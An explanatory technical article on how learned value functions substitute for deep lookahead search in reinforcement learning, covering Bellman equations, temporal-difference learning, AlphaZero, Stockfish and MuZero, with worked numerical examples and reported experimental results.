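# Learned value functions as a substitute for deep lookahead search

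## Value estimates, short search and the worth of open options

A value function estimates how much reward a decision-maker can expect to collect from a given situation onwards. Planning programs use these estimates to cut their search short. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to checkmate, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the first program to defeat a human world chess champion, scored them with a hand-made rule. AlphaZero, a later program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, learned to score them from experience. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, name two advantages of a learned value function: it improves with more data, and it carries over to situations that the program has never met.

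### States, rewards and policies

Learned value functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, base the field on the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state and picks an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives being unsure where an object is as an example of a state, so a state need not be a place.

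The reward defines the task. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the agent for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A program trained this way receives no reward for capturing a queen. If it learns to rate positions with an extra queen highly, that value is instrumental, because it comes from the rewards the queen helps to obtain later.

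A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so the quantity that the agent tries to make large is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late counts as 9, and one that arrives ten steps late counts as about 3.5. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

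The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards when the agent starts there and follows that policy. The optimal value is the expected total under the best possible policy. The two can differ greatly, as a golf example from the textbook shows. Each stroke earns a reward of −1. A player who only putts needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee's value under that policy is −6. The best policy needs only three strokes, two drives and a putt, so the tee's optimal value is −3. A sand trap has a value of minus infinity for the player who only putts, because no putt gets the ball out, but a player with a driver can recover.

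A value estimate is a learned approximation, usually the output of a neural network. The part of the agent that produces it is called the critic. The estimate may approximate the optimal value or the value of the policy the agent follows, and it may be inaccurate in either case.

### Why one step can be enough

Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. Write v_π(s) for the value of state s under policy π, π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a there, and p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability that this action leads to state s′ with reward r. The Bellman equation is then

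v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over everything that might happen. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that wanders at random on a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The four neighbours of the central cell have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Moving to any of them gives no reward, so the central cell's value is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.7.

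For the optimal value, written v∗, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

Suppose an agent knows the optimal value function v∗ exactly. It simulates each available action for one step, adds the immediate reward to the discounted optimal value of the next state s′, and takes the action with the highest sum. That action is optimal for the whole future because v∗(s′) already accounts for the rewards of acting optimally from s′ onward. Searching deeper would not improve the choice. If the agent stored the optimal value of every state-action pair, it could skip the one-step search and pick the action with the highest value.

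Finding v∗ exactly is hard because it requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, states that contain all the relevant information, and enough computing power to solve the equation. Backgammon meets the first two conditions but not the third. It has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve the equation for it. Practical systems therefore use estimates of v∗, which makes the depth of the search matter again.

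### Depth-limited search

A depth-limited search expands the right-hand side of the Bellman equation a fixed number of times and then puts a value estimate V where the unknown v∗ should go. The number of steps simulated is the horizon, H. For a single line of play the planner adds up

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ V(s_H)

and looks for the actions that make the sum largest. Using V in place of the rewards that would follow is bootstrapping. Many controllers then carry out only the first action of the best plan and plan afresh from wherever it leads, a practice known as receding-horizon control. All this requires a model, meaning some way to find out what would follow from any action in any state without actually taking it. A board-game program can get its model from the rules. In a companion survey, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly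 class AlphaZero as a method with a known model and a learned solution.

Deeper search and better value estimates can partly substitute for each other. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a search of several steps as a one-step search that ends in a better value function, obtained by planning the remaining steps exactly. A deeper search therefore improves a poor estimate before the agent acts on it. Discounting also reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, because a search of H steps multiplies the estimate by γᴴ. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.59 at five steps and 0.12 at twenty, and theorists have derived a formal error bound from this effect. In a game without discounting, the factor stays at 1, so deeper search helps only by reaching positions that are easier to judge.

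How much a shallow search can be trusted depends on where its value estimate, V, came from. If V is exactly the value of some existing policy, then acting on a one-step lookahead gives a policy at least as good as the old one in every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with the case of an arbitrary V, for which no such guarantee exists. A network's output nearly always belongs to the second case, because it only approximates the value of a policy. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses a remark by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas that game programs often finish training with a fairly crude estimate, which lookahead then improves during play. The paper adds a counterexample for value functions of a simple linear form, in which the errors can grow without limit during training. Looking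 further ahead may be necessary to prevent this. How well short search works with a learned estimate therefore has to be measured on particular systems.

### Learning a guess from a guess

Temporal-difference learning trains an estimate by comparing each prediction with the next one, instead of waiting until the task ends and comparing each prediction with what happened. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises its predictions for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton traces the earliest use to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which adjusted its score for each position toward its score for the position that followed.

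In the notation above, after a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the simplest version changes the estimate by

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Sutton and Barto work through a drive home from the office. On leaving the highway the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects 10 more. The two add up to 20, so the earlier estimate was 5 minutes too low, and with a step size of one half it rises to 17.5. The driver learns this while still behind the truck. Waiting for the final outcome would have shown that the rest of the trip took 23 minutes and raised the estimate to 19, but only after arrival.

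Sutton and Barto describe updating one estimate from another as learning "a guess from a guess". This is bootstrapping, which the search uses in planning, applied here to training. When the policy stays fixed and a table holds one entry per state, the estimates converge to the correct values for that policy under mild conditions on the step size. In golf, for example, an agent that only ever putts will accurately learn that it needs six strokes to reach the hole from the tee, even if other clubs would take fewer.

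### Two doors and a window

Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of 10, and the agent has no idea which. Opening a door now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The agent can instead go first to a window, which gives no reward but shows which door hides the reward, and open that door on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going to the window is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A planner that looks one step ahead and counts only immediate reward compares 5 with 0 and commits at once. With the right value estimate, 10 for standing at the window with the answer in view, the same planner compares 5 with 9 and goes to look. It never simulates what comes after the window. Its calculation doesn't include the plan "if the prize is on the left, open the left door; if on the right, the right", because the estimate of 10 already accounts for both branches. A planner without the estimate could reach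 the same decision only by searching a second step and working through both cases, so the estimate replaces exactly one step of search here.

The window is an option-preserving state, meaning that the agent can still reach both outcomes from it. The agent can learn to rate it highly from experience, without a built-in preference for open options. Suppose the estimate for the window starts at 0, the step size is one half, and the agent always opens the right door after looking. One visit raises the estimate to 5, which makes the trip worth 4.5, still less than committing. A second visit raises the estimate to 7.5 and the value of the trip to 6.75, so from then on the planner goes to the window.

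The result changes if the agent looks but then chooses a door at random, as a half-trained network might before it has learned to connect what it sees with what to do. Standing at the window is then worth 5 and going there is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so committing, which is worth 5, is better. The window is as informative as before and the optimal value of going there is still 9, but its value under the agent's own policy has fallen. If the agent picks the right door with probability q after looking, the trip is worth 9q, which beats committing only when q exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. A value estimate learned from an agent's own behaviour therefore includes the worth of an option only to the extent that the agent can use it.

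That holds for estimates trained on what the agent actually does next. Q-learning, a widely used alternative, updates each estimate as though the agent will always take the action with the highest estimated value, so its target is the optimal value whatever the agent does. Sutton and Barto compare it with Sarsa, a method that learns from the action taken, on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of -1, a fall gives -100, and both agents move at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its agent occasionally fell off. Sarsa's estimates took the random moves into account and led to a longer, safer path, which collected more reward per attempt. In the two-door case, Q-learning would still value the window at 9 even if the agent kept choosing doors at random. That agent would walk to the window every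 time and average 4.5, when it could have had 5.

Taking the best of several noisy estimates can also make open options look better than they are. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, each with a random reward averaging −0.1, so moving on is always a mistake. But early in training some of the actions look good by luck, and because Q-learning uses the highest estimate, it strongly favours the state with more choices. Double Q-learning, which selects the best action with one set of estimates and scores it with another, almost removes the effect. A high rating for a state with many options therefore does not by itself prove that the options are useful, or even that the agent has learned anything about them.

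For real systems, one question is how much search a learned value estimate replaces. It could be one step, as in the window example, or the thousands of positions that a chess program would otherwise examine. A second question is whether these estimates assign value to resources and open options in themselves, or only for their contribution to the reward in training. Formal work on power-seeking approaches the second question through optimal values, which one measure, POWER, averages over many possible reward functions. A trained critic, however, often estimates the value of the agent's own, imperfect policy. A more direct test, based on the doors example, would be to keep the option available, remove the agent's use for it, and check whether the estimate falls.

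## AlphaZero: how a value network shortens the search

In 1950, Claude Shannon described depth-limited search for chess, which uses a hand-written formula, called an evaluation function, to score the positions where the search stops. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) traces almost all later chess engines to this method. The program assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for itself, a rule known as minimax. Shannon's evaluation function had terms for material (the pieces on the board) and mobility (the number of available moves). A simple version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

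A formula like this depends heavily on the search around it. Suppose the last move the program examines is a queen taking a pawn. The formula counts an extra pawn, although the opponent may capture the queen on the next move. Lai describes the usual remedy, which is to keep following captures until the position is quiet and only then apply the formula.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon went further than Samuel's checkers program by learning to evaluate backgammon positions with a neural network, which it trained by temporal-difference learning on games against itself. It reached master level while searching only two or three plies (a ply is one player's move). Deep Blue had a hand-made evaluation and relied on speed instead. In 1997, its 480 custom chips searched about 200 million positions per second, and it beat Garry Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. Lai estimates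 that Kasparov could examine no more than three to five positions per second.

Some chess programs also used learned evaluations before AlphaZero. One of them, Lai's Giraffe, played at about the level of an International Master. These programs all used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines of play that it has proved cannot affect the choice of move. Neural networks took longer to compute than hand-written formulas, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that alpha-beta programs using neural networks could not compete with those using the faster formulas.

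According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found a good formula for evaluating positions in Go. The better programs evaluated a position by playing quick simulated games, called playouts, from it to the end and averaging the results. AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined playouts with a learned value network. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts in 2017 and used a single network evaluation instead of simulating the rest of the game. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

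### Two outputs from one network

AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The vector p gives a probability for each move. The value estimate v is the expected result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A value of 0.2 could stand for 60 wins and 40 losses in a hundred games, or for 20 wins and 80 draws. AlphaZero doesn't discount later results, so a win in eighty moves counts as much as a win in two.

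A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and the network's move probabilities narrow the tree by focusing most of the search on a few of them. The value estimate makes the tree shallower, because the search can evaluate a position without continuing to the end of the game.

### One simulation in numbers

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds its tree one simulation at a time. For every move a from every position s in the tree, it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, the total W of the values found below that move, and their average Q = W/N. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

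Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is a version of the PUCT formula. The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. U is large for a move that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits to the move accumulate, so the choice depends more and more on Q, the results found so far.

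Take an invented position with White to move, three legal moves, c = 1 and 16 earlier visits, whose square root is 4:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.2 × 4/3 = 0.27 | 0.17 |

The simulation takes B, although the network gave A a higher probability. Black now has two replies, X and Y, and the same formula applies with values from Black's side. The network gave X a probability of 0.9, and its average value over four visits is −0.20, so X scores −0.20 + 0.9 × 2/5 = 0.16. Y has a probability of 0.1 and no visits. An untried move starts with Q = 0, so Y scores 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.20, and the simulation takes Y.

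The position after Y is new to the tree, so it is a leaf. AlphaZero adds it to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The network's move probabilities for this position become the P values for White's next moves. Suppose the value estimate is −0.40 for White, meaning that Y is a strong reply whose earlier move probability was too low. The simulation stops there, two plies deep, and uses −0.40 in place of the rest of the game.

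In the last step, backup, the search passes the new value back along the path. Y now has one visit and an average of +0.40 for Black. Move B goes from five visits with a total of 1.0 to six with a total of 0.6, so its average falls from 0.20 to 0.10. On the next simulation, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.28, so the search switches to A. If it returns to B later, it will try Y again before X, because Y now looks much better for Black. Further visits to Y would pull B's average down towards −0.40, as long as the positions beyond Y also turn out badly for White.

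Minimax would have immediately lowered B's value to −0.40 or below, because Black can choose Y. That is correct if the estimate is accurate, but a neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax passes the largest errors up to the current position, whereas averaging over many leaves tends to cancel them. They give this as a reason MCTS may suit a neural network better than alpha-beta does.

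### Choosing a move and learning from it

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, with noise added to the search so that it also tried unlikely moves. It then picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. In matches it played the most visited move. A move collects many visits only if its average value stays high as the search revisits it, so the visit count is more reliable than an average that may rest on two or three leaves.

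Each position from a training game then supplies two lessons. One is π, the share of visits that each move received. The other is z, the final result of the game from the side of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and the actual result. If the network gives a position 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Averaged over many games, the term is smallest when v equals the average result from such positions. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares. If the search in the example had ended after its seventeenth visit, the shares would be 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, so training would raise B's probability from 0.3 and lower C's from 0.2. The third term, with a small weight λ, keeps the parameters from growing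 too large.

AlphaZero bootstraps from its value estimates during search, but it trains those estimates on the final result of each game. TD-Gammon, by contrast, bootstraps during training.

### Search compressed into the network

AlphaZero starts with random parameters, so its first estimates are worthless. The only reliable information comes from finished games, which the program scores by the rules. Training uses those scores to improve the network's estimates of earlier positions.

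A trap may cost a player the game ten moves later. At first, neither the network nor a short search detects it, so the program falls into it and loses. That player's positions leading to the loss receive the result −1, and training lowers the network's value for similar positions. In later games, the search only has to reach a position that the network now rates as bad, not the loss itself, so it can detect the trap several moves earlier. The program then avoids the trap, plays different games, and learns from their results.

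*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes this as a form of policy iteration, a method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. Search turns the network's move probabilities into a stronger policy, and the program plays games against itself, using search, to estimate that policy's value. Training then teaches the network to predict both the search's move probabilities and the results of the games, and the next round of search uses the updated network. In Moerland and colleagues' terms, a search produces a local solution that covers a few positions and is soon discarded, while the network holds a global solution the program keeps and applies to every position.

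The value estimate therefore approximates the expected result when both sides continue with hundreds of simulations per move. This differs from the optimal value, because the searching program still makes mistakes, and from the result the network would achieve by playing its top-ranked move each time without searching. A won position that requires precise play may have a high value for the program with search and a much lower one without it, just as the window in the doors example was worth less to an agent that could not use what it saw.

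AlphaGo Zero learned openings, life-and-death fights and territory from scratch in about three days. It learned ladders only late in that training, though human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a forced sequence of captures that can run across the entire board, and a single distant stone can decide it. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising. A plausible reason is that a player can read a ladder out move by move with little judgement, while a network has to recognise the outcome from the position where the ladder begins.

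The process also takes a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, with 1,600 simulations for every move. AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate 44 million games. The network's evaluation takes a fraction of a second in a match, but it relies on all of that earlier search.

### The network with and without search

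Silver and colleagues measured how much search still added to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength after a longer training run of 40 days. They entered the raw network in a tournament, where it chose the move with the highest probability without searching. The other programs had five seconds per move. The results are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
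|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, used 176 graphics processors for its search. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which used no lookahead, was rated only 89 Elo points lower, so by that standard training had replaced an entire search. But the same network gained 2,130 points when it could search for five seconds per move. With a gap that large, the raw network would almost never beat the full program.

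The raw player used only the move probabilities, so its rating is only weak evidence of how good the value estimate was. The tournament did not include a player that tried each legal move and chose the position with the best value, which would have been a direct test.

In another experiment in the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same collection of games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. Replacing the older type of network with a more accurate residual network added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting game results. Part of its gain came from faster computation, since one network replaced two. Even so, the experiment shows that the quality of the network greatly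 affects how well the search plays.

### A thousandth of the positions

The best-known figures on how much search AlphaZero saves come from its 2018 match against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion. Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation, combined with alpha-beta search, and examined 60 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. In shogi, with a hundredth of the time, it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

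These ratios overstate the saving in computation. One pass through AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's formula. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's specialised chips. The ratios do show that AlphaZero got much more out of each position it examined.

The match doesn't show how much of this was due to the value estimate, because Stockfish and AlphaZero also differed in how they chose lines to examine and in how they combined the results. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero made up for searching fewer positions by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines, which depends largely on the move probabilities.

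Search remained useful to AlphaZero. In the 2017 tests, its strength grew faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. The 2018 paper traces a search of up to a million simulations from one match position, in which AlphaZero considered one pawn move and eventually played a different one.

### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) directly measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which provides a fixed standard for comparison.

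Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents at many points during training and rated them by having them play each other. The best ones matched MoHex. In the range where strength was rising, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points.

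All of these agents searched 64 positions per move, in training and in the rating games. Jones also had some of the saved 9×9 agents play with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Larger trees made the same agent substantially stronger. Across agents, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play to reach the same strength by a factor of about 15. The saving ends at a tree with one position, because no search is left to remove.

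Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might come up. Training more in order to search less is still attractive for a program that will play many games, because the training is done once and the search is repeated on every move. Much of the training computation is itself search done in advance, since the agents learn from games in which they search before each move.

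The exact rate comes from a 9×9 board in one simple game where perfect play is within reach. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports that part of the result but does not test the exchange between training and search. In Go, the raw AlphaGo Zero network nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, which also suggests that training can replace some search but does not give a rate.

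### How the engines of 2025 and 2026 search

Stockfish 11, which still used a hand-written evaluation, was already 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. The developers added a learned evaluation in August 2020 and removed the hand-written one in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, but they kept alpha-beta search. The learned evaluation comes from a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the calculation from the previous position instead of starting again. This removed much of the speed penalty that had held back earlier neural networks in alpha-beta programs.

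The small network learned much of its evaluation from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, with a large network and a tree search. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, trained its networks on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. This training compresses a slow network's evaluations into a fast one, in the same way that AlphaZero compresses the results of its own search into its network.

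Stockfish 18 uses its fast network in a very large search, examining over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, more than 8,000 times AlphaZero's rate in 2018. The search also corrects its evaluations as it runs, using patterns in the errors it has found so far. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 points to 42.5 in the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish also won the next season's final, against an engine called Reckless.

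Leela's developers have meanwhile focused on improving the network. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes replacing AlphaZero's type of network, in which information spreads from each square to its neighbours, with a transformer, which can relate distant squares directly. When both played without search, the strongest transformer of the time was nearly 300 Elo points better than its predecessor, with fewer parameters and less computation. Users can now run Leela on its value or policy output alone, but tree search is still the default. In Go, the leading open-source program, KataGo, also combines tree search with a network that supplies move probabilities and value estimates, as AlphaZero did.

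## MuZero: searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. In most tasks outside board games, nobody can supply such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model from experience and searches inside it. The paper tests MuZero on three board games and 57 Atari video games. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves in the actual position, but it relies on its own predictions for everything beyond that position.

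Many earlier programs with learned models tried to predict what the agent would see next, which in a video game can mean every pixel of the next frame. Planning with such predictions takes too much computation in large tasks, and much of the detail is irrelevant to the score. On Atari, these programs lagged behind model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly without simulating the future.

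### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's network has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰, an array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f returns action probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does, but from a hidden state instead of a board position. The superscript k in sᵏ counts imagined steps from the present.

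MuZero uses the same Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaZero, but with hidden states at the nodes. When a simulation reaches a new node, it runs g once to get the hidden state and reward, then f once to get the probabilities and the value estimate. It passes back the predicted rewards along the path plus the discounted value estimate at the end. Because Atari scores have no fixed range, MuZero rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1 before it chooses a path.

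Inside the tree, the search can try illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. It also learns to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

### Training on five imagined steps

MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. From a stored moment t, it encodes the real observations with h and then applies g five times, using the five actions that the agent actually took. The network receives no further observations during these steps. It makes its predictions for the present and for each imagined step, and training compares them with the record. The loss is

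l = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The policy target π is the share of the search's visits that each action received at that moment. Both π and the last term are the same as in AlphaZero. A prediction five steps ahead passes through g five times, so training on its error adjusts all three functions together.

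The value target z depends on the task. In board games it is the final result, and there is no separate reward term. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so MuZero waits only ten steps and then bootstraps:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ⁹u_{t+10} + γ¹⁰ν_{t+10}

Here ν is the value that the search computed ten steps later, averaged over its simulations. With the Atari discount factor of 0.997, γ¹⁰ is about 0.97. If the agent scores 100 points on the fourth step and the search value at the tenth is 2,000, the target is about 99 + 1,941 = 2,040, and 95% of it is an estimate. MuZero therefore bootstraps in both training and search on Atari, whereas AlphaZero bootstraps only in search.

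### What the model may leave out

MuZero's hidden state only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, and no term in the loss compares it with the real screen. In Atari, it holds 9,216 numbers, a third as many as one colour frame at the resolution MuZero receives, although it summarises the last 32 frames.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives this idea an exact form. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to every state. A model is value equivalent to the environment for those sets if, for every policy π and function v in them and every state s,

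Σₐ π(a|s) [ r̃(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p̃(s′|s, a) v(s′) ] = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

The tildes mark the model's rewards and transition probabilities. Each side is one Bellman update, so the model and the environment must produce the same updated value for each state. If a flickering lamp in a maze never affects the reward, a model can ignore it and still satisfy the equation for every function v that also ignores it.

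Whether a model is value equivalent depends on the chosen policies as much as on the chosen functions. Suppose the agent with two doors and a window always opens the correct door after looking. A model that predicts a reward of 10 for either door is value equivalent for that policy, because the policy never opens the wrong one. But a search inside the model would find both doors equally good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of models that qualify, until only the true model remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a variant that drops the separate set of functions and requires the model to give the correct long-run value of each chosen policy.

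### Search time in Go and in Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network at each node. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free program, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. But MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points. Rewards are rare in that game, and an agent that never finds one has only rewards of zero to learn from.

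Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied how long the trained program could search. For Go, MuZero had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. Its strength kept rising as search time increased to ten seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. The learned model therefore still worked in searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

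In Atari, MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its mean score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. It already played well with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy output without search.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found support for this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained versions of MuZero that could turn hidden states back into observations, and found that the dynamics function learned better hidden states in 9×9 Go and Gomoku than in three Atari games. But search can also add more in Go, where one precise sequence can decide the result and longer searches kept improving play throughout training. Search helped much less in Ms. Pacman, and the good one-simulation scores suggest that by the end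 of training the policy output alone provided most of the benefit of search.

In Atari, search helped far more during training than during play afterwards. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Ms. Pacman by replacing MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removing the search, while keeping the network the same size. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero still learned to play effectively with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight actions.

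### Removing search from training and from play

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of search in eight tasks. Three were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts. The fourth was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The fifth was 9×9 Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. In the other three, the agents had to swing a simulated double pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a simulated cheetah run and make a simulated humanoid stand up.

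Full MuZero uses search to compute the policy targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues removed these uses in different combinations. When an agent did not search to choose actions, it picked them from the policy output. To remove deep search from the targets, they limited the agent to looking one step ahead when computing them. The table gives the scores, rounded to whole numbers, with 0 for an untrained agent and 100 for full MuZero. None of the agents in the table searched during the test, and the tasks where this lowered scores most come first.

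| Task | Deep search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

An agent with neither use of deep search reached a median of 47. Search during training therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and search at test time adds the last ten or so points. During training, using search to choose actions leads the agent to better situations to learn from. Using search to compute learning targets helps it learn better from the data it has. In Sokoban, an agent with only the better data never learned to solve puzzles, while in Acrobot, an agent with only the better targets learned nothing.

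Removing search at test time caused much larger drops than average on two tasks. The Go agent's win rate against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot agent's score fell from 620 to 203. The share of Sokoban puzzles solved fell from 97% to 85%, and the other five tasks lost between zero and about 12 points. The Go result is consistent with AlphaGo Zero, whose raw network was also far weaker than the full program.

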